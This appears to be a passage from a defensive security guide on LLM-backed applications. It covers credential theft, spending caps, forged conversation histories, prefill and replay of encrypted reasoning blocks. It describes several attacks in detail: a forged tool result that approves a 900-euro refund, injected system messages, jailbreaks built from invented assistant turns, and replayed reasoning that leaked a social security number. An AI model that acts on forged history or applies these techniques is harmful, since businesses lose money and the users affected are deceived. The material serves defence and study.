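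DPoP also doesn't help if the thief requests the token, since whoever makes the request supplies the key. In Grant De Swardt's case, someone used a stolen Claude session to create new access tokens for Claude Code. Even with DPoP, the thief could have linked those tokens to a key they controlled, so the browser session needs its own protection.

### Tying a browser session to one device

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association for login standards, discusses DPoP alongside Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a method for protecting browser cookies. DBSC is a draft standard of the W3C, the main web standards body.

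Google's engineers developed DBSC because they concluded that software alone can't reliably stop malware from copying cookies. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) explain that malware can read the same files and memory as the browser. Chrome began encrypting sensitive browser data more strongly in 2024, but according to Okta, infostealer developers quickly found ways around it. DBSC therefore uses a key in the computer's security chip.

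When a user logs in, the site's reply tells the browser to start a bound session (Rubery, *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*). The browser has the chip create a key pair and sends the public key to a registration address on the site. The site stores the public key and issues a short-lived cookie, which lasts ten minutes in the example in W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials explainer*. When the cookie expires, the browser holds back the next request and contacts a refresh address. The site replies with a random value, the chip signs it, and the site issues a new cookie if the signature is correct.

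A thief can use a copied cookie for the rest of its ten minutes but can't renew it on another computer. The chip doesn't have to sign every request, which is important because signing is slow. In Google's measurements, half of all signatures took more than 200 milliseconds and one in twenty took more than 600. By the explainer's estimate, about 60% of Windows users had suitable hardware, and that share was growing.

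Sites may keep an ordinary long-lived cookie for everyone else. Google's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* explains that Chrome can fall back to such a cookie, for example when the user's settings block the short-lived one. But if the site accepts the long-lived cookie from any computer, a thief can steal that one instead and avoid the chip.

Malware that remains on the computer can keep using the session. W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), excludes this case from its goals. Its designers expect only that malware will have to act on the victim's own machine, where security software is more likely to detect it. Malware already present when the user logs in can do more harm, because it can register a key that its operator controls, which lets the operator use the session from elsewhere even after the user removes the malware.

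Logging in to one site with an account from another gives malware a similar opening. If the user is already logged in to Google, a site that accepts Google accounts may not ask for a password, so malware can start a login itself and register its own key. To prevent this, the W3C draft has the site accept only the key that the browser has already registered with the account provider. Ackerman and colleagues list this feature as still in development.

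Google made DBSC publicly available in Chrome on Windows in spring 2026. According to VPNCentral's *Google starts rolling out device-bound Chrome sessions*, Google's release notes say that Chrome 147 brings the feature to macOS. In May, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced that DBSC was on by default for Google Workspace users on Windows. Google says that session theft fell significantly among protected sessions but gives no figures. Okta's August batch included unexpired Google tokens, but some of them may have been useless on another computer, so they don't contradict Google's claim.

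Chrome can protect a Claude or ChatGPT session only if Anthropic or OpenAI adds the registration and refresh addresses to its site. Ackerman and colleagues name Okta as a tester and Microsoft as a design partner, but don't mention Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Certificates and workload identity for servers

On an encrypted web connection, normally only the server has to prove its identity, using a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* describes this as an addition to the API key. Once a customer activates a trusted certificate for its organisation or for one project, every request there needs both the usual credential and an accepted client certificate. A thief who finds the API key in a configuration file can't use it unless they also find the certificate's private key, which may be in the same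 folder.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, offers mutual TLS to enterprise customers on request, according to xAI's *mTLS Authentication*. The main cost is the risk of an outage. If a certificate expires or the company activates the wrong one, its software can't reach the model. OpenAI therefore tells customers to start with a non-critical project and test a recovery path before they turn the check on for production traffic.

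Workload identity federation lets a company do without a stored API key. Many cloud platforms give each program an identity token, a signed statement of which program it is and where it runs, and renew it automatically. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* explains how a program exchanges this token for access to a model:

1. An administrator tells Anthropic which platform to trust. The administrator also writes a rule that sets out which identity tokens Anthropic should accept and which service account they can act for.
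2. The program sends its identity token to Anthropic and names the rule.
3. Anthropic checks the platform's signature, compares the token with the rule and returns an access token.
4. The program sends the access token with its requests and repeats the exchange before it expires.

Anthropic's access token lasts an hour by default, and the administrator can set this to anything from one minute to a day. The token can't last longer than twice the time left on the identity token, though it always lasts at least a minute. If the identity token has ten minutes left, for example, the access token lasts at most twenty.

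OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes a similar exchange for the company's API and a trial version for Codex, its coding tool. The resulting tokens can't carry administrative permissions, and administrators can limit their other permissions. OpenRouter forwards requests to many providers, and its *Workload identity federation* describes the exchange it offers to business and enterprise customers.

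The access token is usually still a bearer credential, which anyone holding it can use, since neither OpenAI's guide nor Anthropic's includes a DPoP step. At Jet Night's rate, an hour's access is worth $125,000 and a minute's about $2,100, so a stolen token can still be worth a lot within its default lifetime. OpenAI offers a variant in which the token alone is not enough. The program uses a certificate to obtain the token, then must present an accepted certificate with the token on every request.

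Malware running on the server can get around all of these measures for as long as it stays there, because it can use the program's identity token or private key exactly as the program does.

A carelessly written rule can also grant access without any theft. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects, issues identity tokens that include the repository and branch (the version of the code) a job came from. If a company's rule accepts tokens from any of its repositories, anyone who can change a job in the least important one can obtain model access. OpenAI's example rule accepts only tokens from the main branch of one repository.

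If an old API key remains in a program's settings, Anthropic's software libraries use it instead of the identity token without warning. The company may then believe it has stopped using API keys while its software still depends on one. Anthropic recommends checking which credential the program uses and then revoking the old key.

The exchange is also one more service that can fail. Anthropic's libraries first try to renew an access token two minutes before it expires, and report an error if they still can't renew it 30 seconds before expiry. If the exchange were down for those 90 seconds, the shop's assistant would stop even though the model was working.

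### Limits on projects, models and network addresses

Auth0 recommends a separate key for each application, with access only to what that application needs. Someone who steals a support assistant's key then can't use it to read the accounting software's files. Separate keys also make it easier to tell where a leak occurred, because unusual use shows up under one key.

OpenAI lets customers limit requests and text tokens for individual models within a project, according to its *Rate limits and spend with Terraform*. The shop could set very low limits for every model its assistant doesn't use. Jet Night's subscribers sent about 17 requests a second at roughly $2 each, or about $125,000 an hour. Limiting the model the assistant does use to 60 requests a minute would reduce the cost of the same kind of traffic to $7,200 an hour. The shop should limit text tokens too, because otherwise a thief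 could send fewer but longer requests.

Some services also accept a key or session only from listed network addresses. This is stricter than checking whether the location looks plausible. Okta found that tools for using stolen sessions let thieves route their traffic through a proxy, which can make it appear to come from near the victim. Such a proxy doesn't help if the service accepts only the company's own addresses. Address lists work well for a server with a fixed address, but they can lock out developers who work from home and cloud programs whose addresses change.

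These limits only work if the thief can't change them. Unit 42 warns that criminals with a privileged developer account can create new keys, activate models, remove billing limits and switch off alerts and logging. Few people should have those permissions, and the credential that calls the model should never have them.

### Spending caps and their arithmetic

A spending cap works only if the provider enforces it. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes hard limits, at which OpenAI rejects further requests with an error, and alerts, which notify the customer but let requests continue. OpenAI says enforcement of hard limits is "not instantaneous", so the final bill can slightly exceed the limit.

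OpenAI has changed how its project budgets work. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, welcomed a new monthly project cap in May 2024 because OpenAI promised to reject requests that exceeded it. In *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that the budget had become a "soft" threshold that did not stop requests. Anyone with an old project budget should check that it is a hard limit.

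Google offers spending caps for projects that use Gemini, but its billing data can be up to ten minutes late, according to *Google Gemini API Now Has Spend Caps* on the developer blog VibeCodeHQ. VibeCodeHQ expects a project to exceed its cap only slightly. That expectation is reasonable for ordinary use but not for a thief spending $35 a second. The table assumes the thief spends at this rate from the first second and that nothing else limits use.

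| What stops the spending | Time until it stops | Cost to the victim |
|---|---|---|
| $500 cap, enforced immediately | 14 seconds | $500 |
| $500 cap, with billing data ten minutes late | about 10 minutes | about $21,300 |
| Alert that someone acts on after an hour | 1 hour | $125,000 |
| Alert at night that someone acts on in the morning | 8 hours | $1 million |

Rate limits greatly reduce the losses that build up while billing data is delayed. With a limit of 60 requests a minute, a ten-minute delay would cost about $1,200 instead of $20,800. Okta reports that Anthropic also lets users set caps on keys, but doesn't say how quickly Anthropic enforces them.

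A monthly cap protects large companies less. Suppose a company usually spends $100,000 a month and sets its cap at $150,000. A thief can spend the remaining $50,000 in 24 minutes at the end of the month, or the full $150,000 in 72 minutes on the first day.

A cap also stops the victim's own software. If a thief uses up the shop's $500 in 14 seconds, the support assistant goes offline until someone raises the cap or a new month begins. A busy sale could have the same effect. Auth0 warns that interrupting important automated processes may cost more than the stolen usage. For the shop, an afternoon without its assistant is better than a $125,000 bill, but a company whose warehouse depends on model calls may prefer a higher cap and a stricter rate limit. If each application has its own project and cap, a theft from one doesn't interrupt the others.

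### Noticing misuse

Thieves usually test a key before they use or sell it. Help Net Security describes a group that collected keys from public GitHub repositories and tested them with requests too small to trigger the victims' alarms. Many alarms compare spending or traffic with the usual amount. A short question with a one-word answer is enough to confirm that a key works, but it costs a fraction of a cent and makes no visible difference to a busy application's traffic.

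A test request may also be unusual because it comes from a new network address, calls a model that the application never uses, or uses a key that has been idle for months. An alarm for these signs can go off before the expensive requests start, but it may leave little time to respond. Unit 42 has seen resellers use a leaked credential within minutes, so the alarm should trigger an automatic limit and not just an e-mail.

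Lists of known attackers' addresses and programs help less. Unit 42 published several addresses that had sent malicious requests, along with a label that the sending program gave itself, beginning "Go-http-client/2.0". Many legitimate programs written in the Go language send that label by default, so a company that blocked it could stop its own software. A thief could also easily change the label.

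Alarms on usage volume become useful once the thief starts to spend heavily. Auth0 recommends recording the normal number of requests and text tokens at different times, so that a regular rush at the end of the month doesn't look like an attack. But a patient thief can stay within the normal range. The attackers Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks.

Changes to the account are rarer than model requests, so they are easier to monitor. Mandiant advises companies to watch for changes to AI accounts and services, such as a newly enabled model service. Reviewers should also check new keys and higher spending limits, and they shouldn't trust a name just because it looks familiar. One intruder disguised a new account as an internal tool for reducing bills. Another registered a web domain that resembled the name of one of the victim's machines and used it to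 pass the company's model access to a reseller.

Websites can look for a sudden change of device or network address during a session. This catches some thieves, but it also flags honest users who travel or switch from an office network to a phone. If a site has a million sessions a day and wrongly ends one in a thousand, it logs honest users out of 1,000 sessions a day. That may be acceptable, because those users only have to log in again. Wrongly cancelling an application's key is more serious because the application stops working, so a provider or company could first reduce a suspicious key's rate limit while someone investigates.

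### Revoking access and recovering

Ending a stolen browser session doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens a thief created with it, such as the Claude Code tokens in De Swardt's case. If the provider records which session created each token, it can cancel all the tokens from that session together. Otherwise, someone has to find every token and key individually.

If charges are still rising, the owner should cancel the stolen credential immediately from another computer. A full recovery then has four steps:

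1. Remove the malware from the infected device, or reinstall its operating system, before anyone logs in there again.
2. Change the password from a clean device and end all sessions. Then revoke everything that the thief could have created from them, including tokens for coding tools, connections to other applications, API keys and service accounts.
3. Replace every API key that was stored on the device or that the account could reach. If nobody is misusing a key, create the new one first, move the software to it and delete the old one when its traffic stops. If a thief is using the key, delete it at once and accept the outage.
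4. Save the logs and review them from the earliest likely date of infection. Check what the thief could have read in stored conversations, files and databases, and replace any passwords or keys found there. Restore any spending limits, alerts or logging that the thief switched off.

Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, also advises checking other accounts that use the same passwords, because an infostealer takes more than AI credentials (*Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access*, 2026).

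Auth0 recommends replacing keys regularly even when there is no sign of theft. This does little against a fast thief. If a company replaces its keys every 30 days, a key stolen at a random moment stays valid for 15 more days on average, and Jet Night's supplier needed only eight hours. Regular replacement is more useful against forgotten copies in old code or backups. Each replacement can break a program that someone forgot to update, which is one reason to automate the process.

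Revoking a credential can't recover personal information that a thief has already copied. Okta found readable names, phone numbers or e-mail addresses in 17.7% of the 44,791 distinct web tokens in its batch, most of which had nothing to do with AI services. Even after such a token expires, a criminal can use it to learn which service a person uses and write them a convincing phishing message.

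## Conversation history that the client can rewrite

A customer can mislead the shop's assistant without a stolen credential if her own browser stores the conversation. Suppose the shop's server checks her login, adds the system instructions and tool definitions, and forwards whatever list of turns the browser sends. She can then edit any turn with her browser's developer tools.

### A 900-euro refund that nobody approved

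The shop might give the assistant a second tool, `ask_colleague`, so that an employee can approve refunds above 50 euros within the chat. The tool shows the case to an employee and returns the decision as a tool result. When an honest customer complains about a 900-euro espresso machine, the model calls `ask_colleague`, an employee approves the refund, and the model calls `refund`.

A dishonest customer can forge an employee's approval. She writes a history containing her complaint, a call to `ask_colleague`, a tool result that reports an approval, and an assistant turn that promises the money. She gives the call and the result matching identifiers, as the format requires. In her newest message, she asks the assistant to go ahead. The server forwards the history, and the provider receives a well-formed request from the shop's own account.

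The model then reads a rule that requires an approval, along with a false record that the approval was given. If it calls `refund` for 900 euros, it is correctly following the shop's instructions given that record, so training it to follow instructions more strictly wouldn't help. The refund goes through only if the code behind `refund` also relies on the conversation. Code that checks the shop's own records will find no approval.

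If the server also accepts role labels from the browser, the customer can add a system message that removes the 50-euro rule. Microsoft warns about this in its security guidance for AG-UI, a protocol that connects user interfaces to AI agents (programs in which a model calls tools, often repeatedly). According to the guidance, a browser with direct access to the agent's server can insert system, assistant and tool messages and define new tools whose descriptions contain instructions for the model.

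Some software runs a forged tool call before any model has read it. *Trusted Message History*, a documentation page for the agent framework Strands Agents, explains that the framework's Python version immediately runs any tool call in the most recent message. Whoever wrote the history therefore chooses the tool and its arguments. If the shop used this framework and passed it the browser's list of messages, the customer could write the call to `refund` herself.

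Strands Agents recommends building the history from the application's own records. For applications that can't, it supplies code that repeatedly checks the end of the history and removes tool calls, because removing one message may leave another call at the end. Such filters are easy to get wrong. Pydantic AI, another framework, removes unanswered tool calls from histories that browsers submit. Rapid7, a security company, lists a flaw in that filter, which picked the position to check before it had finished discarding other messages. If it then discarded an empty message at the end, a forged call just before that message could remain in the history. The flaw affected 1.x versions from 1.88.0 until the fix in 1.107.1, and 2.x versions before 2.5.0.

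### Websites that trust the browser's copy

Many small businesses add a chatbot to their website with a ready-made plugin. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 such plugins in *When AI Meets the Web* and found that eight accepted some or all of the conversation history from the browser without checking its integrity. The others kept the history on a server, used a provider's storage feature, or held it in a WebSocket, a connection that stays open between browser and server.

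The researchers found about 8,000 websites using the eight plugins by searching an archive of web pages from August 2024 for traces of each plugin's code. This method also counts chatbots that no longer work. When the researchers visited 200 of the sites in their full list, a chatbot answered on 125. If the same share applies to the eight plugins, about 5,000 sites had a working chatbot with this weakness. The makers of the most widely used plugin made critical fixes after the researchers reported their findings, but many other plugins were still vulnerable when the study appeared.

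In controlled tests, forged histories with false system messages made attackers three to eight times as successful at getting a chatbot to do something outside its job, such as writing code. Strict system instructions could block this, but they gave much less protection when the attacker wanted the chatbot to call one of its tools with particular arguments, as the customer with the espresso machine does.

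### What forged turns do to a model's behaviour

Forged turns can also make a model's safety training less effective. In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (2025), Microsoft researchers Russinovich and Salem gave 18 models an invented assistant turn in which the model seemed to have already offered to help with a forbidden request. They tried 11 kinds of request up to five times each and checked the outputs by hand. Only two versions of Llama 2, an older Meta model, refused everything. Most of the successful attacks worked on the first attempt.

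The researchers counted a request as successful if any of five attempts worked, which favours the attacker. They also didn't report results for the same requests without the forged turn, so the study doesn't show how much the forgery added. A model may write a rant full of swear words about inflation, one of the milder tasks, without it. All 18 models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

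The paper identifies a design flaw in stateless APIs, which accept the client's record of the model's earlier replies. This flaw doesn't depend on those numbers. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, a blog post about the paper, explains that providers chose this design because it is easier to run at a large scale. The post contrasts it with ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which keep the conversation on their servers, so users can't replace earlier turns. The difference lies in the interface, since OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was among the models that the researchers jailbroke by supplying the history themselves.

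In Snyk's demonstration, the car-rental assistant at first refused to cancel a booking, as the company's terms required. The tester then inserted an invented conversation in which the assistant had exempted him from the terms as a loyal customer and confirmed the cancellation. When he asked the assistant to confirm the cancellation again, although none had taken place, the model called the function that deleted the booking.

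In this case the history was on the server, and Snyk reached it through an unrelated search page. The page had an SQL injection flaw, which let a visitor's input run as a database command, and Snyk used it to write the false turns into the chat table. Snyk sells tools that find such flaws and built this simplified application itself, so the demonstration proves only that the attack is possible. That is enough to show that a shop can't trust its stored turns just because customers' browsers have no direct access to them.

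### Imitated turns inside an ordinary message

A customer who can't alter the list can still type what looks like a transcript in which the assistant has already agreed to the refund. Her whole message arrives as one turn labelled `user`, whereas a forged turn has its own entry in the list, and the provider's software gives it a genuine assistant or tool label. The shop can prevent forged turns completely by not accepting a list from the browser, but it can't prevent imitation in the same way because customers have to be able to type.

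In an early study of imitation in 2024, Wei and colleagues gave a model a real dialogue, added a message containing a second, false dialogue, and asked the model to repeat its own last reply. If it repeated the reply from the false dialogue, it had treated the imitation as part of the real history. The researchers used another language model to search for the most convincing layout for the false dialogue. With the best layouts, the eight models in this test repeated the planted reply in 82 to 99% of trials.

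The researchers first discarded the dialogues on which a model failed even when they forged its history through the API, so the percentages show how close imitation came to real forgery. The models included GPT-3.5 and small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, all long out of date, so the figures don't apply to current models. But the cause may remain. In the 2026 study by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, the style of a text also outweighed its role label inside four newer open-weight models.

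Wei and colleagues also showed that a few earlier turns can strongly influence a model. They asked models whether they agreed with stereotypes about various groups. When they used the API to add two turns in which the assistant agreed with similar statements, the average agreement of one model, Vicuna, rose from 7% to 69%.

A filter that searches messages for suspicious wording is a poor defence. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) compared several defences on the same attacks and harmless conversations. The classic pattern-based defences flagged 35 to 50% of the harmless ones. In another test, filters stopped every planted instruction that had the expected form. When the researchers reworded the instructions, 47.7 to 49.5% got through, about the same as in the control runs.

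### Replies that the client begins

If the last turn in a request has the assistant label, some models continue it as if they had generated the beginning. Developers call this prefill and use it, for example, to make a model start its answer in a required format. An attacker can use it to start the answer with words of agreement.

Anthropic now refuses prefill on its newer models. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that both models return an error for a request with prefill, as Claude Fable 5.1 already did. An earlier Anthropic guide says the same of Claude Fable 5. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), the release notes for the agent-building framework Agno, states that Claude 4.6 and later models don't support prefill on any platform the framework connects to. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with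 trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn reported the same refusal from Claude Opus 4.7 on the data platform Databricks. These sources cover only Anthropic's models.

There is one exception, which applies when a newer Claude model refuses a request partway through its answer. The API may then return a credit token for a retry on another model. According to the API reference, the client can send the unfinished answer back as a prefill with this token, even to a model that normally rejects prefills. The client must use the token within five minutes, keep the rest of the request the same, and add only the partial answer it received. Anthropic accepts this prefill because it can compare the text with what its own model wrote.

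The ban on prefill doesn't stop the customer with the espresso machine, because her history ends with her own message. The false approval is in an earlier assistant turn, and Anthropic still lets developers write those themselves. When a conversation ends with an assistant turn, Agno's software automatically adds a user message so that the newer models will accept it.

Anthropic has a separate check on earlier turns, but only when the client returns the model's encrypted reasoning blocks. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API rejects such a block if anyone has changed the system instructions, tools or messages that came before it. Anthropic introduced the check to stop people from extracting the reasoning to train other models. A wholly invented conversation contains no reasoning blocks, so the check does not apply to it.

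### Keeping the history on the server

The simplest fix is to accept only the newest message from the browser. The shop's server loads the earlier turns from its own database, adds the customer's text as a user turn and sends the result to the provider. It then saves the reply and any tool results. Microsoft recommends this arrangement for AG-UI, where a trusted server accepts only plain text or simple preferences from the user and builds everything else itself. The customer can still write that a colleague approved her refund, but the claim will appear in a user turn.

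Russinovich and Salem caution that storing every user's conversations could be expensive. For the shop, the storage costs almost nothing. A conversation of 20 turns with 1,000 characters each takes about 20 kilobytes, so 1,000 such conversations a day add up to about 600 megabytes a month. A service with 100 million such conversations a day would need 2 terabytes a day for the text alone. It would also have to make each conversation quickly available to whichever server receives the next message.

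The shop has to control who can write to the database as well. The search page in Snyk's demonstration didn't need write access to the chat table, and a database account without that permission would have stopped the attack. Snyk also suggests storing a hash, or fingerprint, of each conversation to reveal changes to the text. The hash has to be calculated with a secret key kept outside the database. Otherwise, an attacker who can write to the table can calculate a new hash and replace the old one if it is stored in the same place.

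### Signing the history

A message authentication code (MAC) is a fingerprint of this kind. A server computes this short tag from some data and a secret key, and nobody without the key can produce the correct tag for altered data. With a MAC, the shop can leave the history in the browser and still detect most changes. For each turn i, the server computes

```
t_i = MAC_k(conversation, user, i, role_i, content_i, t_(i-1))
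```

Here k is the secret key, which never leaves the shop's servers. The other inputs are the conversation ID, the customer ID, the turn number, the role label, the turn's content, and the previous turn's tag. The first turn uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous tag. Because each tag depends on the one before, the eighth turn's tag covers all eight turns, and the browser only has to send back that tag.

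When a new message arrives, the server proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the customer's identity from her login and ignores anything the browser's list claims about it.
2. It recomputes the tags from the first turn to the last and compares the final result with the tag from the browser. If they differ, it rejects the request.
3. It adds the new message with the role `user`, calls the model, and adds the reply and any tool results.
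4. It computes tags for the new turns and returns them to the browser with the latest tag.

The server must encode the inputs so that two different sets can never produce the same data. If it just joined them, conversation 12 of customer 3 would begin with "123", and so would conversation 1 of customer 23. Writing the length of each field in front of it removes the ambiguity. The browser must also return the text exactly as it received it, because a changed space or line break makes a legitimate history fail the check.

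The table shows what happens when a customer tries to manipulate a signed history.

| Change to the history | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a turn, such as changing "declined" to "approved" | Detected | The new content changes that turn's tag and all later ones |
| Deleting a turn from the middle | Detected | The next turn has a different number and a different tag before it |
| Swapping two turns | Detected | The number and preceding tag of each turn no longer match |
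| Splicing in turns from another conversation | Detected | The server computed their tags with another conversation's identifier |
| Dropping the latest turns | Missed | The shorter history ends with a tag that the server really issued |
| Continuing again from an old point | Missed | The old history and its tag are still valid |

The two missed cases can cost money. Suppose an employee declines the 900-euro refund in turn six. The customer resends the first four turns with the tag she received for them and asks again. The model receives a genuine conversation that contains no refusal. If the assistant had instead paid her a small refund in turn six, she could remove that payment from the record in the same way and ask for it again.

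She can also return to the most promising point as often as she likes. If the model wrongly agreed in 2% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, she would have an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Even if the shop stores the history itself, she can try again by starting a new conversation, so the shop should limit the number of attempts per customer in either case.

To detect dropped turns and old branches, the server has to store the latest tag of each conversation and accept only a history that ends with it. A typical tag is 32 bytes long, so a million conversations need 32 megabytes, compared with 20 gigabytes for their full text in the example above. But the server now needs a shared record after all. If two requests arrive at once with the same tag, it must let only one continue. And if the connection fails after the server has updated the tag but before the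 reply reaches the browser, the customer is left with an old history that the server will reject. The server should keep its last reply for a while so it can resend it.

Signatures can be useless if the server's check covers only part of the conversation. The security company Pen Test Partners tested the chatbot on the website of the train operator Eurostar and found that the browser sent the whole history with every message. The server signed messages that passed a content filter, but checked only the newest one's signature. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) reports that the tester altered earlier messages and got the model to reveal its system instructions. In the construction above, the newest tag depends on all the earlier turns, so his changes would have invalidated it. Eurostar later fixed the flaws, although the tester said he couldn't tell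 whether it had fixed all of them completely.

Giovanny and colleagues tested how well fingerprints of this kind detect changes to stored turns. They made 126 changes with each of three model families, and the check found all of them without a false alarm. A perfect score is to be expected, because the check compares two strings and doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The test shows that the program works on the changes the researchers made, but not how it would perform against an attacker who obtained the key or exploited a check the developer had forgotten.

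Russinovich and Salem suggest that the provider sign the history instead. This would help the provider enforce its safety rules, because it could reject assistant turns that its model never wrote. But it would also reject examples that developers write to show the model how to answer, and conversations that began with another company's model. Nor would it help with the refund. The shop's software produces the result of `ask_colleague`, and the provider can't tell whether an employee really gave that answer, so the shop has to sign the result.

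### What a valid tag does not show

A valid tag proves that the shop's server recorded a particular turn at a particular place in this customer's conversation. It doesn't show that the content is true. If the customer types that an employee approved her refund by phone, the server signs her message like any other, including any text in it that imitates other turns. It also signs the courier's note that a tool fetched. If the model misreads the note and tells the customer she will get 900 euros, the server signs that reply too.

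Microsoft classes assistant and tool messages as untrusted, along with user messages, in its developer guidance for Agent Framework. The model is an external system, and tool results may contain text that users or outsiders wrote. A tag doesn't change this classification, because a turn may already have contained a false statement when the server signed it. Giovanny and colleagues likewise treat integrity and truth as separate properties. They found that their checks did not detect a false claim when an attacker split it across several turns that each looked harmless.

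An approval can be genuine and carry a valid tag without authorising the requested refund. It may be for another order or a smaller amount, or the employee may have since withdrawn it. Before it pays, `refund` has to check for a current approval covering this order and this amount.

### When the client can keep the history

Leaving a conversation with the client has several advantages. If the shop has no copy, an attacker who breaks into its database can't read old conversations, and the shop doesn't have to find and delete them when a customer asks. This advantage is smaller if the provider keeps its own copy, as OpenAI does by default. A user who holds the history can also move it to another application or continue it with another company's model. The service is also simpler to run and expand, because any server can answer any request without looking up the conversation.

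Many legitimate programs change earlier turns. A user may correct a typo in an old message and continue from there. A coding tool may replace the first hours of a long session with a summary so the conversation still fits in the context window. Anthropic acknowledges such uses in explaining its check on reasoning blocks, and names summaries, inserted reminders and changes to the available tools.

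A server can support these changes without accepting an arbitrary history. To correct a typing error, the browser could ask the server to replace the customer's third message and remove everything after it. The server would check that the third message is hers and sign the new version. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes an option for the API to return a signed summary, which the client then sends in place of the turns it covers. If users can go back to an earlier point, payments and other actions need a record outside the conversation, because going back doesn't undo them.

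In some applications, forging the conversation history can harm only the user who does it. For example, a writing assistant may have no tools or secret instructions, and its user may pay for her own requests and be the only person who reads the answers. If she rewrites the assistant's last draft and sends it back as the model's own work, she has only edited a text. Signing the assistant's messages would complicate the program without protecting anyone.

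That is no longer true if someone else pays or is affected by the answer. The website owners in the study by Kaya and colleagues may have to pay when a visitor uses their chatbot to write code. A forged history that gets past a model's safety rules may help the user harm other people, even if the application has no tools. According to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*, Eurostar had not connected its chatbot to the customer database, so the tester could not have used it to reach other passengers' data. The same flaw would have been much more serious in a chatbot that could change bookings.

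A forged conversation can also mislead employees. If the customer sends the shop a copy of her chat in which the assistant promises 900 euros, and the shop has kept neither the text nor a tag, the employee handling her complaint can't tell whether the assistant made that promise.

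## Encrypted reasoning that the client stores and sends back

The shop can read every visible turn in a conversation, but not the encrypted reasoning blocks it stores alongside them. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still accepting such blocks even from people who had copied them from someone else's conversation.

### Why the client carries the reasoning

A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers. When the customer with the broken grinder asks for her 80 euros, the model might compare the amount with the shop's 50-euro rule, conclude that it needs approval and call `ask_colleague`. The employee's decision reaches the model only in the next request, and a stateless API keeps nothing between requests. Without the earlier reasoning, the model would have a record of the tool call but not the reason for it. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models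 using the Responses API* recommends giving a model its previous reasoning because this improves results and lowers cost.

The provider could store the reasoning, but some customers don't allow that. OpenAI offers them an arrangement called zero data retention. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company then treats every request as if the caller had set store=false, even if the caller asked for storage. So the customer's software has to carry the reasoning from one call to the next.

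Providers don't want to send the reasoning as readable text, because competitors could use it to train their own models and it may contain dangerous details that the model leaves out of its answer. They therefore encrypt it and keep the key. Under zero data retention, the provider stores no copy but can still read the one the client sends back.

### The formats at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

In the format of Anthropic's *Thinking*, the model's turn in the refund case would look roughly like this:

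```
{
  "role": "assistant",
  "content": [
    {"type": "thinking",
     "thinking": "",
     "signature": "LONG-UNREADABLE-STRING"},
    {"type": "tool_use",
     "id": "toolu_01",
     "name": "ask_colleague",
     "input": {"order_id": "1047", "amount": 80}}
  ]
}
```

Despite its name, the `signature` field contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. The `thinking` field holds at most a summary, written by a different model, and recent Claude models leave it empty by default. When Anthropic withholds part of the reasoning for safety reasons, the API returns a separate `redacted_thinking` block with the encrypted text in its `data` field. A program that checks only for `thinking` blocks loses these and breaks the conversation.

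While a tool call is open, the shop's server must return every reasoning block unchanged. Once the model has finished its turn, the server may omit old blocks, but it may not omit a block between two that it keeps.

OpenAI returns a separate item of type `reasoning`, with the encrypted text in `encrypted_content`. The blog post *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Willison, 2026) gives instructions for producing sample output in this format. On OpenAI's developer forum, *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)* gives a short example in which the program appends the model's whole output to its next request.

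Google attaches the encrypted reasoning to another part of the reply, such as a piece of text or a function call. Google's *Thought signatures* calls the field `thought_signature` and says that Gemini 3 models check it more strictly than earlier models do. Google's Gemini API guide, *Thought Signatures*, says that Gemini 3 returns an error if a signature is missing during function calling, even at the lowest thinking level.

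These documents tell developers what to send back, but not how the encryption works. Outsiders have had to work that out by experiment.

### What Green could replay

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (May 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green described a weekend of changing, moving and resending encrypted reasoning blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies' APIs rejected a block if he altered any of the encrypted data, but they accepted unaltered blocks in the wrong order, in other sessions and in other accounts. OpenAI also accepted them across models, while the Claude models were less consistent.

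An API may accept a replayed block without the model using it, and in most of Green's trials the block had no visible effect. But in one case he had a model reason about a social security number, then replayed the block in a new session on a different account. GPT-5.5 produced the same number there, although nothing in the new conversation mentioned it. His attempts to recover other secrets this way largely failed, because the models mostly followed the original instruction not to reveal them.

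He inferred that each provider was probably using one global key for all its customers. This is the simplest explanation, but the experiments don't prove it. A provider could have a separate key for each account and still accept blocks from other accounts, if each block included its key's ID and the server never checked that the key belonged to the caller. Customers are exposed to the same replay in both cases.

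Green also described a risk for chat applications. If the shop's server forwards whatever list of turns the browser sends, a customer can add a reasoning block to the list. She can't write the block herself, but she can open her own account with the provider, have the model reason about a subject of her choice, and insert the resulting block. The block will pass the provider's check for alterations because the provider's own model produced it.

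### How the length of reasoning can reveal a secret

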